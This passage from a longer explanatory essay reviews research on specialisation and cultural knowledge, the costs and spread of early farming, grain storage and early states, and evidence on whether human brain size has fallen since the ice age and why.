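| 1,000 people in a stable environment | about 2,850 | about 3,540 |
| 1,000 people in an environment that keeps changing | about 2,150 | about 1,700 |
| 200 people left out of 1,000 | about 850 | about 170 |

Ten guilds do better than one only in populations of more than 813, and the best number for 1,000 people is four. The gain from specialising is modest here, about a quarter more tools, but the possible loss is much greater. If a disaster or a migration leaves only 200 people, the divided population keeps 5% of its tools, compared with 30% for the undivided one.

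Ben-Oren and colleagues also compared populations that each had a suitable number of guilds for their size. When both fell to 200 people, an undivided population of 300 kept 68% of its tools, while a population of 2,500 with ten guilds kept 1%. The researchers call this an even more extreme result, but it is harder to interpret than the comparison in the table, which is fairer, because the first population had lost a third of its people and the second had lost 92%.

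The model makes specialisation look worse than it probably is by assuming that guilds can't write anything down and that a carpenter can't teach a potter. But it also assumes that all the guilds are the same size and that some members of each always survive, which makes specialisation look better. A real band of migrants might not include a single healer.

The study then tested the predicted link between size and specialisation using the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of societies around the world. It counted how many of eight activities, such as metalworking, pottery and boat building, were mainly the work of a small minority of skilled adults. Among 953 societies, larger ones had more specialised crafts. The link held after the study allowed for related languages and the productivity of the local environment. This fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a full-time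 potter needs many customers.

They suggest that the Norse settlement in Greenland may have failed partly because it was too specialised for its size. Norse farmers arrived in AD 986, numbered several thousand at most, and disappeared near the end of the fifteenth century after losing touch with other Norse communities. The Inuit, who had fewer specialised occupations, survived there. There are many other explanations, some unrelated to knowledge, so Greenland is a possible example of the danger but weak evidence for it.

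Evidence for the gains is easier to find in modern economies. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* describes American counties where immigrant groups took up different trades, with Germans brewing, English people making textiles and Scandinavians cutting timber. These counties later produced more than counties with few immigrants or counties split between two large rival groups.

*Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) argues that specialisation also enforces cooperation, because a specialist has to rely on other specialists, while a generalist can manage alone. A smith, for example, needs grain from a farmer, who needs tools in return.

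### Were foragers generalists?

In the worked example, foragers shared 90% of their knowledge. No one has measured the real figure, but foragers certainly did not all know the same things. According to Henrich and Muthukrishna, the first and most lasting division of knowledge was probably between men and women. Women often specialised in caring for infants and in work they could do with small children around. Some people also became experts in medicinal plants, shamanism, or difficult crafts such as making fires, arrows and skin boats. Citing a 2008 paper by Henrich and Robert Boyd among others, they add that trade between groups may have let whole communities specialise.

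Knowledge also differed by age. Muthukrishna told Carroll about droughts so rare that only a grandmother remembers the last one, and she leads her group to safety past the mountain. He had heard from the anthropologist Kim Hill that such things really happen. This is only an anecdote, but a group without writing would plausibly need its oldest members in rare emergencies. Young Aka men who learn elephant hunting from great hunters specialise by skill.

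Some forager societies were more elaborate than the small wandering band people usually picture. Lenton and Scheffer (2024) note in *Spread of the cycles* that foragers could have permanent settlements, crafts, trade and social ranks where wild food was concentrated. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow go further in *The Dawn of Everything*, describing the world before farming as one of "bold social experiments".

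Present-day foragers are an imperfect guide to life before farming because most of them deal with farmers. The Agta of the Philippines spend about 75% of their working time on foraging and the rest on farming and paid work, according to *Cooperation and partner choice among Agta hunter-gatherer children*. They also trade much of what they catch and gather to nearby farmers for rice, so they depend on specialists in another society.

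Knowledge was already divided before farming, so farming's larger effect was probably on who had to find food. A forager famous for his arrows most likely still hunted. Once farmers grew more than they ate, a few people could make pots or smelt metal all year and get their food from others. But for most families, this kind of specialization probably came late. An early farmer who grew her own wheat, built her own house and ground her own flour may have been about as self-sufficient as her foraging ancestors, though her skills were different. The modern city surgeon's total dependence on others came with towns and trade.

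Specialisation may also help explain why larger populations have more complex culture in studies of food producers but not in studies of hunter-gatherers. Ben-Oren and colleagues point out that food producers tend to have more guilds as well as more people.

### Did farming make people worse off?

The evidence mostly suggests that farming was a harder way to get food than foraging, so ease probably doesn't explain why it spread. *Malthusian assumptions, Boserupian response in models of the transitions to agriculture* (2011) notes that present-day hunter-gatherers spend much less time getting their food than farmers and herders do. Many of them live on land that farmers don't want, so past foragers in richer places may have needed even less time. On the other hand, present-day foragers can get help, tools and rice from their neighbours.

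Samuel Bowles, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, estimated how many calories prehistoric foragers and early farmers produced per hour of work. In *The cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) found that foragers were about 50% more productive, so early farmers would have produced about two-thirds as much food per hour. The Associated Press (2011) reported three-fifths. By either figure, farmers had to work considerably longer for the same meal. The estimate covers cereals grown with hand tools, so it is weak evidence about farmers who also had animals to milk or to pull a plough.

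This result seems to conflict with Muthukrishna, who told Carroll that farming produces food "more efficiently". Both claims can be true, because an hour of farming produced less food than an hour of foraging, but a hectare of wheat fed far more people than a hectare of woodland. Muthukrishna's argument about population requires only the higher yield per hectare. But his talk of surplus energy can mislead if it suggests that individual farmers had energy to spare.

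Skeletons are the main evidence on health. Work in the 1980s found that people generally became shorter and had more signs of bone disease when they took up farming. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reviews later studies, which largely confirmed the fall in height, though in a few places height stayed the same or rose slightly for a while. The review attributes the decline to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and infections that spread in permanent settlements. Bowles argued in New Scientist (2011) that poor health among early farmers doesn't prove their fields produced too little food, because people living close to one another and to their animals catch more diseases. He therefore estimated yields separately.

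Hardship caused only part of the fall in height. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to estimate how tall people's genes would have made them. This genetic height was high among European hunter-gatherers and dropped sharply when farming arrived. Part of the change in Europe therefore happened because genetically shorter people moved in, and it would have happened even if everyone had eaten equally well. Anyone who compares only the bones of foragers with those of the farmers who came after them will overestimate how much farming harmed health.

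*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* tracked body size, diet and population over 30,000 years in the central Mediterranean, using data that included the heights of 361 people and the weights of 334. The first farmers differed from earlier people in important ways, but they were also part of trends that ran for thousands of years before and after the change to farming. Farming probably made many early farmers shorter and sicker, but the size of the effect varied a good deal from place to place and is still hard to separate from ancestry and from changes already under way.

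### How farming could spread anyway

A way of life can spread even if it is unpleasant, provided the people who follow it have more surviving children. The best evidence that farmers did comes from cemeteries. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel's comparison of 200 cemeteries, which showed a fairly abrupt rise in fertility after farming began in the northern hemisphere. In the Levant, estimated births per woman rose from 4.5 to 10. According to the same review, however, prehistoric population figures depend on indirect evidence, and radiocarbon dates show subtler rises and falls in population in some regions.

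Differences among the Agta point in the same direction. According to *Demography of grandmothering*, in 2014 settled Agta mothers, who farmed more, could expect 7.7 births over a lifetime, while mobile mothers, who foraged more, could expect 6.6. More than a third of Agta children died before the age of 15, so births alone can't show which group was growing faster. If children in both groups survived equally well, the settled families would raise about 17% more children in each generation. Starting from equal numbers, their descendants would outnumber those of the mobile families by more than four to one after ten generations. The settled families would lose this advantage only if their children's chance of surviving was at least 14% lower, so farming could spread even if it made children somewhat sicker.

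Lenton and Scheffer mention two reasons why settled women would have more children: a family that doesn't have to keep moving can be larger, and children are useful on a farm but seldom on a hunt. Biology may contribute too. *Impact of energy availability and physical activity on variation in fertility* explains that heavy physical work and a poor diet tend to delay or suppress reproduction, and that women often have more children once they get labour-saving technology. But a farming family with too little food could have fewer children than a foraging one. Among the Lese, who farm in central Africa, poor nutrition is associated with weak ovarian function and low fertility.

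Bowles concludes that early farming owed its success to "social, military, and demographic advantages" more than to any saving in labour. A farming family could be hungrier than its foraging neighbours and still belong to the group that grew to fill the area. Most of these farmers had not driven anyone out, but their case shows that a way of life can spread without benefiting most of the people who live it.

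### Why it was hard to go back

Individual farmers who disliked the work could at first return to foraging. Lenton and Scheffer explain why this option later disappeared. Wild food is limited, so each extra forager brings in less as an area fills up. As long as there is spare land, an extra farmer can clear another field and harvest about as much as the last farmer did. Above a certain population density, it makes sense to plant as well as forage. If the population falls or wild food becomes more plentiful, people can give up planting.

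Farming also raises the number of people the land can feed, and once the population grows past what foraging can support, people can't all go back to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valley can feed 100 foragers or 500 farmers. While 80 people live there, they can plant wheat in some years and not in others. When there are 300, a return to foraging would leave 200 of them without food. Each family may have had good reasons for planting an extra field, and the valley could come to depend on wheat without anyone intending it.

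Several things speed this up. A larger population has more chances to improve farming, and Lenton and Scheffer list irrigation, terracing, manure and draught animals among the improvements that let still more people live on the same land. Clearing forest for fields and pasture leaves less wild food for anyone who would rather hunt. Lost skills may also matter, since people who have ploughed all their lives, as their parents did, might not know which roots are safe to eat. Cultural evolution theory would predict such a loss, but it is hard to detect in the archaeological record.

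An older dispute concerns whether population growth or increased food production came first. The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population rises to the limit set by the food supply. Ester Boserup reversed the order in 1965, arguing that a growing population forces people to farm more intensively, which takes more work. *Malthusian assumptions, Boserupian response in models of the transitions to agriculture* points out that the process she describes needs population pressure to get started. Lenton and Scheffer's explanation allows for both effects, since crowding can push people into farming, and more food then produces more crowding.

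Of competence, dependence and influence, farming most clearly changed dependence. Farmers may have been as competent as foragers, but they came to need farming in a way that the first planters had not. They depended on a whole system of fields, stores and neighbours, and no single family could reduce that dependence much by leaving.

### Stored grain and the people who controlled it

People in Jordan built structures to hold extra grain 11,000 to 12,000 years ago, according to KUNC's *Why Humans Took Up Farming* (2013). Stored grain protects against a bad harvest, and *A methodological approach to the study of archaeological cereal meals* links it to the growing populations of the Near East. Storage also makes wealth possible on a new scale, because a settled family can fill a granary and refuse to share it, while foragers who move often can own only what they can carry.

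*Ultrasocial Origin of Our Existential Crisis* emphasises that farmers began to produce and manage their own food supply, whereas foragers had used what was available. To be safe in an emergency, farmers had to grow more than they needed, so in most years they had food left over. Whoever controlled the surplus could support craftsmen, priests or soldiers.

Cereals are also unusually easy to tax. They ripen at a predictable time in fields that anyone can see, and an official can measure the harvest, take a share and store it for years. Roots can stay hidden in the ground and deer move around, so both are harder to tax. The New Yorker's *How Civilization Started* (2017) discusses the political scientist James Scott's account, in which cereals made larger populations and the first cities possible.

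States began to appear about 7,000 years ago, several thousand years after farming. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimate that farming regions under a state had three times the population density of those without one. Productive farms could also feed armies. States with armies defeated groups without them, and larger states defeated smaller ones, so rulers had to organise more people to survive. *Nutrition and Health in Human Evolution* reports that over the following millennia, ordinary people lived in denser settlements with steeper hierarchies, tighter control of resources, and more violence and famine.

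Grain made hierarchy easier but not inevitable. Some foragers had social ranks without growing crops, and some farming societies actively resisted inequality. Graeber and Wengrow also deny that farming was the origin of private property. The long gap between the first fields and the first states supports them, because kings should have appeared sooner if stored grain led directly to them.

These early states do not fit well with Kulveit and colleagues' idea that people have influence because others need them. Early rulers needed farmers as much as any government ever has, yet hierarchies grew. One likely reason is that the farmers had nowhere else to go. Most could no longer return to foraging, and if they stopped work, they would starve before their rulers did. Being needed may have protected them from complete neglect, since rulers depended on their taxes, but it gave them much less of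 a say than it later gave workers who could organise, vote or move to another town.

### A slow change with a very late reward

The "Neolithic revolution" was gradual for the people who lived through it. At Jeftelik in western Syria, people harvested wild cereals about 14,000 years ago, roughly 2,000 years before farming. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that cutting them with sickles was a minor part of a flexible way of gathering plants. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition* describes the later move to domesticated crops in the Fertile Crescent as a series of small steps, each of which gave people slightly more control over their food. The exact steps are uncertain and are partly inferred from what foragers have done in recent times.

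Many people adopted farming only partly, as the Agta have, or gave it up. Lenton and Scheffer point to historical cases of farmers who became foragers again, and to many pre-industrial societies that mixed farming and foraging. Graeber and Wengrow also reject the idea that taking up farming was irreversible. These cases are consistent with the account of how farmers became trapped, which predicts that people can go back while their numbers are low. They show that a community could farm for a long time and still be able to stop, and that communities became trapped at different times in different places.

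The losses in health were not permanent either. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. They found signs of stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by a gradual recovery over 6,000 years. Some of the recovery may reflect later migrations rather than better food, since the genetic study also found that Europeans' genes for height changed over this period.

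Whether farming made people more prosperous depends partly on the period. Morris's *Prosperity in the very long run* treats prosperity as a matter of energy, starting from the roughly 2,000 kilocalories a person needs each day. Scholars still disagree about whether farming raised or lowered prosperity. Muthukrishna believes that the large gains came only with fossil fuels. In passages in Behavioral Scientist's *Understanding Energy Is Essential to Understanding Ourselves*, he writes that until the 1700s people could do only as much work as their own muscles and those of their animals allowed, however clever they were. Child survival, wealth and most other measures of progress then rose steeply.

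Farming made this possible, because an industrial society needs most of its people to do something other than grow food. But the benefit came more than 11,000 years, or some 400 generations, after the first fields. Industry also brought a new kind of dependence. Muthukrishna told Carroll that about four billion people, half of everyone alive, owe their lives to fertiliser that factories make from natural gas and nitrogen in the air.

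## Have human brains shrunk, and is shared knowledge the reason?

Since the 1930s, anthropologists have reported that human braincases are smaller than they were during the last ice age, with the loss usually estimated at about a tenth. One explanation is Henrich's idea that specialists who share mental work each need less brain. If he is right, old skulls are physical evidence that people became less competent on their own. But brains may have shrunk for some other reason, and a smaller brain may work just as well. A few researchers doubt that brains shrank at all.

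### Measuring brains that have decayed

Brains rarely survive burial, so researchers measure endocranial volume, the space inside the skull. They can fill the skull with mustard seed or shot, make a cast of the inside and see how much water it displaces, or scan the skull and compute the volume. The brain takes up about 92% of this space, and fluid and membranes fill the rest.

In *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, Hawks (2011) warns against mixing these methods because they can give systematically different results. Tattersall (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, cites a fossil skull from Java that measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by scan. That 89 ml gap is close to the 100 to 150 ml that most researchers think brains have lost, although an intact skull from a recent grave should be easier to measure than a damaged fossil.

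Nobody has measured the inside of most old skulls. In 1988 the anthropologist Maciej Henneberg compiled measurements of nearly 13,000 skulls, mostly their outside length, breadth and height. He averaged the three, subtracted twice the thickness of the bone, and used a statistical formula to convert the result into a volume. In the figures for European men that Hawks reproduces, this internal dimension falls from 144.1 mm to 138.5 mm and the estimated volume from 1,567 ml to 1,391 ml. The entire fall in volume comes from a difference of 5.6 mm, or about 31 ml per millimetre. Because the thickness of the bone is subtracted twice, an error of half a millimetre in it would also shift an estimate by about 31 ml, and in some populations the bone became thinner over time.

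Estimates of brain shrinkage depend as much on which skulls are sampled as on how they are measured. Women's brains are about 150 ml smaller than men's on average, according to *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* (Saniotis, Grantham and colleagues, 2020). If men made up 70% of an older sample and 50% of a recent one, the average would drop by 30 ml even if neither sex had changed. Larger people also tend to have larger brains, so a sample of tall hunters would have a higher average than a sample of short farmers for that reason alone.

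Regional differences can mislead in the same way. Populations in cold places have larger braincases on average than those in warm places, and Europeans today have relatively large ones. Ice-age skulls come disproportionately from Europe, while recent skulls come from all over the world. A simple comparison of the two groups could therefore show a worldwide fall even if braincase size had not changed in any region.

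### How large was the fall?

Hawks avoided the regional problem by looking for places with both old and recent skulls. Europe has the best series. These are Henneberg's averages for men:

| Period in Europe | Endocranial volume (ml) |
| --- | --- |
| Mesolithic (the last foragers) | 1,567 |
| Neolithic and Copper Age | 1,496 |
| Bronze and Iron Ages | 1,468 |
| Roman period | 1,452 |
| Early Middle Ages | 1,449 |
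| Late Middle Ages | 1,418 |
| After the Middle Ages | 1,391 |

The largest drop, 71 ml, comes with the arrival of farming. But the Mesolithic average relies on only 35 skulls, compared with 1,017 for the next period. Many of Europe's first farmers were also newcomers, so some of this drop, like some of the fall in height, may reflect migration. Excluding this drop, the fall is 105 ml, or 7%.

The other regional series have much less data. In northern China, men's average volume fell from 1,510 ml about 6,000 years ago to 1,400 ml today, but each ancient sample had only 10 to 20 skulls, and people in the north and south of China may differ by 100 ml even now. In Australia, 19 men from the end of the ice age averaged 1,405 ml and 23 recent men averaged 1,272 ml. The southern African series has just 12 skulls from before 2,000 years ago. In ancient Nubia, on the Nile south of Egypt, skulls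 got slightly larger and then slightly smaller between about 3,400 and 600 years ago, with no clear trend.

None of these would be convincing alone, but four regions show a fall of at least 100 ml among men, and it is hard to think of a measurement or sampling error that would affect all four in the same direction.

Worldwide comparisons find falls of similar size but disagree badly about when they began. Ruff, Trinkaus and Holliday (1997), in *Body mass and encephalization in Pleistocene Homo*, studied brains and bodies over nearly two million years. Scientific American's *Rambling Road to Humanity* reports their finding that brain mass peaked at about 1,440 g some 75,000 years ago and has since drifted down to 1,300 g. Jeffrey Stibel has published two estimates, one in *Decreases in Brain Size and Encephalization in Anatomically Modern Humans* (2021) and the other in *Climate Change Influences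 Brain Size in Humans* (2023). The current dispute began with DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, who put the fall far later than almost anyone before them. DeSilva's team later collected 90 years of such work in a table, *Studies demonstrating a decrease in recent human brain size*, from which most of these figures come:

| Study | Skulls | Fall | Period of the fall | Suggested cause |
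| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Henneberg (1988) | 12,800 | 13.5% | Since the Mesolithic | Lighter skeletons |
| Ruff and colleagues | 136 | 11.1% | Last 35,000 years | Smaller bodies |
| Hawks | Several earlier collections | About 7% | Last 10,000 years | Perhaps food and energy |
| Stibel (2021) | 158 | 5.4% | Last 50,000 years | Smaller bodies |
| Stibel (2023) | 298 | 10.7% | Last 15,000 years | Climate |
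| DeSilva and colleagues (2021) | 985 | 11.5% | Last 3,000 years | Knowledge held by groups |

The studies are not fully independent, because some reuse earlier data. Hawks reanalysed Henneberg's figures, for example, and Ruff and colleagues drew on an earlier worldwide collection.

### Did it happen 3,000 years ago?

DeSilva and colleagues assembled 985 skulls from the last ten million years, including those of fossil apes. Of these, 699 date from the Holocene, the warm period that began 11,700 years ago. The team looked for change points, which are times when the rate of change in brain size shifted.

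The method fits a line with bends in it. With a single bend at time τ, the equation is

log V = a + bt + c(t − τ)

where V is volume, t is time, and the last term counts only after τ. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. A computer searches for the position of the bend that leaves the smallest errors. DeSilva and colleagues found three bends. Brain growth sped up 2.1 million years ago and slowed somewhat 1.5 million years ago. The third bend, where brains started to shrink, came out at 3,000 years ago, with a 95% confidence interval of 5,000 to 1,000 years ago. After that, the logarithm (to base 10) of volume fell at a rate of 17.16 per million years. Over 3,000 years this comes to 0.051, or a fall of about 11%. It is some 50 times as fast as the fastest growth in the data.

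Dating a bend in the trend requires enough skulls from around that time. Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, pointed out that only 23 of the skulls came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, and that these came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China. Another 578, more than half the sample, came from the last 100 years. Of those, 165 were from Australian hunter-gatherers and 307 were from a Philadelphia collection with no record of which people had lived in farming societies. With so few skulls in between, a steep recent fall is hard to distinguish from a gentle fall over 10,000 years, because both would start and end at about the same brain size.

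The choice of skulls can greatly affect the results. Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, applied the same software to 193 fossils, all more than 10,000 years old. Weber found one bend at 2.1 million years ago, as DeSilva and colleagues had, but the other at 113,000 years ago instead of 1.5 million.

Villmoare and Grabowski repeated the analysis with modern humans only. They averaged the skulls from each century so that the most recent century would not dominate, and looked at the last 300,000 years and then the last 30,000. They found no significant bend in either period (p = 0.74 and 0.26), and concluded that human brain size has been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

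That conclusion goes too far. Averaging by century gives 578 recent skulls no more weight than one skull from 2,000 years ago. This removes the imbalance but discards most of the sample's information about recent people. A test on a few dozen noisy averages could easily miss a real fall of 10%. The paper also reports almost the same slope, with an identical margin of error, for both periods, so one of the two results is probably a copying mistake.

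DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, replied with a corrected data set. They dropped the Philadelphia skulls, added 13 from the sparse period, and removed four young Neanderthals and a skull they had counted twice. The 136 modern humans from before the Holocene averaged 1,458 ml, and recent people averaged 1,304 ml. When they weighted recent people by the population of each continent, the recent average rose to 1,328 ml, still 9% below the earlier figure.

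The reply is much less persuasive about the date. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues concede that the large number of recent skulls may have made the fall look later than it was, or hidden earlier changes. To support a date of 3,000 years ago, they show that skulls from before and after then differ significantly. But they would have found this even if the fall had begun 15,000 years ago, because most of the skulls in the younger group come from the very end of the period.

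Better support comes from Henneberg, who concluded in 2004 from more than 14,000 skulls that most of the fall had happened in the last 3,000 years. A Chinese series also shows faster change after about 3,500 years ago. But in Henneberg's earlier European averages, only 77 ml of the 176 ml fall came after the Bronze and Iron Ages. So a fall since the ice age is likely, but its date is uncertain by tens of thousands of years.

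### Which causes fit the dates?

Smaller bodies are the simplest explanation for smaller brains. Ruff and colleagues found that people in the Pleistocene, the epoch before the Holocene, were about 10% heavier than people today. Scientific American reports that bodies have shrunk faster than brains over the last 50,000 years, so the ratio of brain size to body size has gone up.

Hawks tested this explanation with a formula from genetics that predicts how much one trait changes when natural selection acts on another. The formula uses the correlation between the two traits and how much each varies for genetic reasons. Brain size and body weight correlate at only 0.29 in living people, so the formula predicts that brain size falls by 4.3 ml for each kilogram of body weight lost. Average body weight has fallen by at most 5 kg in the last 10,000 years, which would account for about 22 ml. A fall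 of 150 ml would have required a loss of about 35 kg, more than half of people's body weight.

A weakness of this argument is that the correlation probably understates the link between brain size and lean body mass, because much of the difference in weight between people today is fat, which has little to do with brain size. Stibel (2021) compared skulls with matching skeletons and found that brains had shrunk roughly in proportion to lean body mass.

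Smaller bodies may explain a good part of a decline in brain size that began 35,000 or 50,000 years ago, but they explain little of a recent one. European men stayed about the same height over the last 4,000 to 6,000 years while their braincases shrank by around 100 ml. Earlier, between the late ice age and the Mesolithic, their average height dropped from 174 cm to 165 cm while their braincases apparently got larger.

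Climate could also explain the shrinkage, but with a different start date. Beals, Smith and Dodd (1984), in *Brain Size, Cranial Morphology, Climate, and Time Machines*, argued that moving into cold regions changed the shape of people's heads and so helped to enlarge the braincase. If so, brains might have shrunk again as the world warmed. Stibel (2023) compared 298 skulls from the last 50,000 years with climate records and found smaller brains in warmer periods, with the change starting roughly 15,000 years ago.

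The last ice age ended only once, so anything else that changed at about the same time, such as how people got their food, would also correlate with warmth. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, which covers about a million years, links temperature to body size but links brain size to other variables. Stibel's finding on rainfall is also hard to interpret, because the published abstract associates dry periods with larger brains, while the description of the data, *Global climate change and Homo brain size*, associates them with smaller ones. Warming also can't explain a fall in brain size that began 3,000 years ago, more than 8,000 years after the ice age ended.

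Diet might explain the shrinkage, because brains use so much energy. Early farmers often ate too little protein and caught more infections, which the body also needs energy to fight. Hunger might have stunted children's brains, or natural selection might have favoured people whose brains needed less food. DeSilva and colleagues reject this explanation because a decline 3,000 years ago came too late to fit it. That objection is weak because the date is so uncertain. The Australian skulls are better evidence against the explanation, since they show a fall of 130 ml among people who never took up farming.

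Some researchers think that humans domesticated themselves. Dogs, cattle and sheep have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and people may have bred tamer descendants by removing the most violent members of their groups. Proponents date this to about 300,000 or 80,000 years ago. But DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues found no trend in human brain size during the Pleistocene, so proponents have to explain why brains took so long to shrink.

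Tattersall's explanation has the same difficulty. He suggests that language and symbolic thought, which he dates to around 100,000 years ago, let people think better with less brain tissue. But by his own figures, the brains of people in the late ice age, who had been using symbols for tens of thousands of years, still averaged 1,499 ml, compared with 1,330 ml today.

### Could shared knowledge be the cause?

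DeSilva and colleagues prefer an explanation like Henrich's. They suggest that once people could store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions as groups, a large brain was no longer worth the energy it used. The world's population grew from about 5 million at the start of farming to over 100 million by 3,000 years ago. Writing appeared about 5,000 years ago, at the early end of their estimate for when brain size fell.

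The possible causes depend on when any shrinkage began. If it began 3,000 years ago, about 9,000 years after the first farming, planting crops can't have been the immediate cause, though cities, states or writing might have been. If it began 15,000 or 20,000 years ago, before farming, nothing that grew out of farming can have started it. Only the later date favours shared knowledge over the other explanations, and that date is the least secure part of the evidence.

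The regional evidence doesn't fit the shared-knowledge explanation well either. In Australia, people lived in small groups without writing or states, yet their brains seem to have shrunk as much as those of Europeans. DeSilva and colleagues point out that hunter-gatherers have complex social networks too, but ice-age hunter-gatherers presumably also had them, so the networks can't explain the change. Nubia had kingdoms and large neighbours for most of the period its skulls cover, yet the skulls show no clear fall in brain size. Even where writing existed, very few people could read until recent centuries, so writing is unlikely to have affected how many children most people raised.

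The cultural brain hypothesis also points the other way. It predicts smaller brains when copying gets worse or knowledge becomes harder to reach, but writing improves copying and makes knowledge easier to reach. To explain how a growing stock of knowledge could lead to smaller brains, Henrich must also assume that specialists have less to learn in total than generalists did. Specialists may simply learn different things. For example, a potter who has never tracked a deer has spent years learning about clay, kilns and customers.

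### What ants can show

Since nobody can run experiments on ancient people, DeSilva and colleagues turned to ants. Some ants live in huge colonies, divide up the work and farm fungus. There are more than 14,000 known ant species, so researchers can compare simple ant societies with complex ones.

The ant evidence is mixed. Among fungus-growing ants whose workers are all of one type, species with larger colonies have smaller brains, which fits the hypothesis. In other comparisons, workers from larger colonies have larger brains. Weaver ants, which cooperate to build nests, have larger centres for learning and memory than garden ants of the same body size, whose societies are simpler. However, the weaver ants' brain tissue seems to use less energy. In one leafcutter species, the mid-sized workers have the most varied tasks and unusually large learning centres. This suggests that a narrow job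 needs less brain, but it compares workers within one colony, so it doesn't show whether brains shrink as societies grow. Mole rats, the mammals whose societies most resemble those of ants, show no clear link between social life and brain size.

Ants also differ from people in that most workers don't reproduce. A worker whose brain uses less energy but is less capable can still spread her family's genes if the energy saved helps her mother, the queen, produce more offspring. People have their own children, and someone who is worse at finding food or avoiding danger is likely to raise fewer of them. DeSilva and colleagues mention this difference and accept that the comparison has limits, but the difference removes the main reason to expect the same result in humans.

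They also cite *Shrunken Social Brains?*, a computer model by Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues. Its simulated robots are discs with two wheels, two sound sensors and a loudspeaker, and each has a "brain" of two or three neurons. Some robots evolved alone and others in pairs that could hear each other. In every generation, the program kept the robots with the highest neural entropy, a measure of how varied their neurons' activity was, and made altered copies of them. After 2,000 generations, robots in pairs had higher entropy than solitary ones, and three-neuron robots had higher entropy than two-neuron ones. In the most important comparison, two-neuron robots in pairs did not differ significantly from three-neuron robots alone.

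DeSilva and colleagues describe this as small brains reaching the same level of "behavioral performance" as larger ones. But the robots had no task to perform, and varied neural activity is not the same as ability. The solitary robots also received no signals of any kind, so the model compares having partners with having no input at all, rather than with living alone in a real environment. The model also has no penalty for extra neurons, so nothing in it favors having fewer. Robots with partners still had higher entropy with three neurons than with two. At most, the model shows that a brain's activity depends partly on what it interacts with.

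### How small brains could spread

Relying on others to remember things doesn't cause people to have children with smaller brains. A scribe who never memorises a list may get worse at memorising, but his daughter inherits the same genes she would have anyway. If human brains shrank genetically, people with somewhat smaller brains must have left more surviving children, generation after generation. Shared knowledge could have helped by removing the disadvantage of a smaller brain. Smaller brains would then have spread because of their advantages, such as needing less food or making birth easier.

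It would have taken remarkably little. Breeders use a simple equation to predict how a trait will respond to selection:

R = h²S

Here R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes passed on by their parents. The strength of selection, S, is the gap between the average of everyone and the average of those who become parents, counting each parent once for every surviving child.

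Suppose that brains shrank by one standard deviation in 3,000 years, or about 110 generations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ. For endocranial volume it is about 150 ml.) The change per generation is then 1/110, or 0.0091 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.5, selection has to be

S = 0.0091/0.5 = 0.018

standard deviations per generation. This is less than 3 ml. If the population were split in half by brain size, the smaller-brained half would need only about 5% more surviving children than the larger-brained half. Studies of twins suggest a heritability nearer 0.9, in which case a selection strength of 0.010 would do. If the fall took 10,000 years, the figure for a heritability of 0.5 is only 0.005.

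Chance is a poor alternative explanation for the shrinkage in a large population. Random differences in who has children typically move the average by √(h²t/N) standard deviations in t generations, where h² is heritability and N is the number of people who breed. With 10,000 parents and 110 generations, the change is 0.07 standard deviations, which is far too small. In an isolated group with 100 parents, it would be 0.74. Chance could therefore matter for small bands of foragers, but it would make brains grow in some bands and shrink in others.

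Because such weak selection is enough, the calculation can't help identify the cause. A slight advantage in a famine, in childbirth or in getting along with neighbours would have been enough, and no one could have noticed it at the time.

### Perhaps genes had little to do with it

Hawks doubts that living conditions explain the fall in brain size. Brains reach 90% of their adult size early in childhood, and differences in brain size among people today are mostly genetic. But a trait can be highly heritable within a population and still change a lot when everyone's circumstances change, as height has in many countries.

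Brain size has apparently increased too. DeCarli, Maillard and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants*, compared brain scans of people born between the 1930s and the 1970s. Those born in the 1970s had 6.6% more space inside their skulls than those born in the 1930s, according to Concussion Alliance's *Increased brain size and volume may underly reduction in dementia incidence*. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, was 5.7% larger. These increases were independent of height, age and sex.

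For a skull of 1,300 ml, a 6.6% increase is about 86 ml, more than half the low estimate of the fall since the ice age. Natural selection could hardly have caused this in 40 years, since by the breeder's equation it would have to be about 40 times as strong as in the calculation above. Better conditions early in life are a much more likely cause. The participants were mostly white, healthy and well educated, as Technology Networks' *Human brains are getting bigger* notes, so people elsewhere may not have gained as much.

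This finding weakens the case for a genetic fall. If good conditions can add 6.6% in two generations, hunger and childhood disease could have taken away a similar amount. Most of the "modern" skulls in the long-term comparisons belonged to people born before these improvements, so part of the fall may already have reversed. Poor conditions are a less obvious explanation for Australia, where people did not live in crowded farming villages, but the evidence on early Australians' health and body size is too thin to rule out that explanation.

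### Does a smaller brain make a person less able?

People with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Saniotis and colleagues cite a 1996 review, by researchers who believed in the link, in which correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.35 and averaged 0.21. At that average, differences in brain size account for less than 5% of the differences in scores. Even if brain size caused the entire correlation, a fall of one standard deviation in brain size would lower the average score by about 0.21 standard deviations, or three IQ points, which is less than the estimated effect of one extra year of school in Norway.

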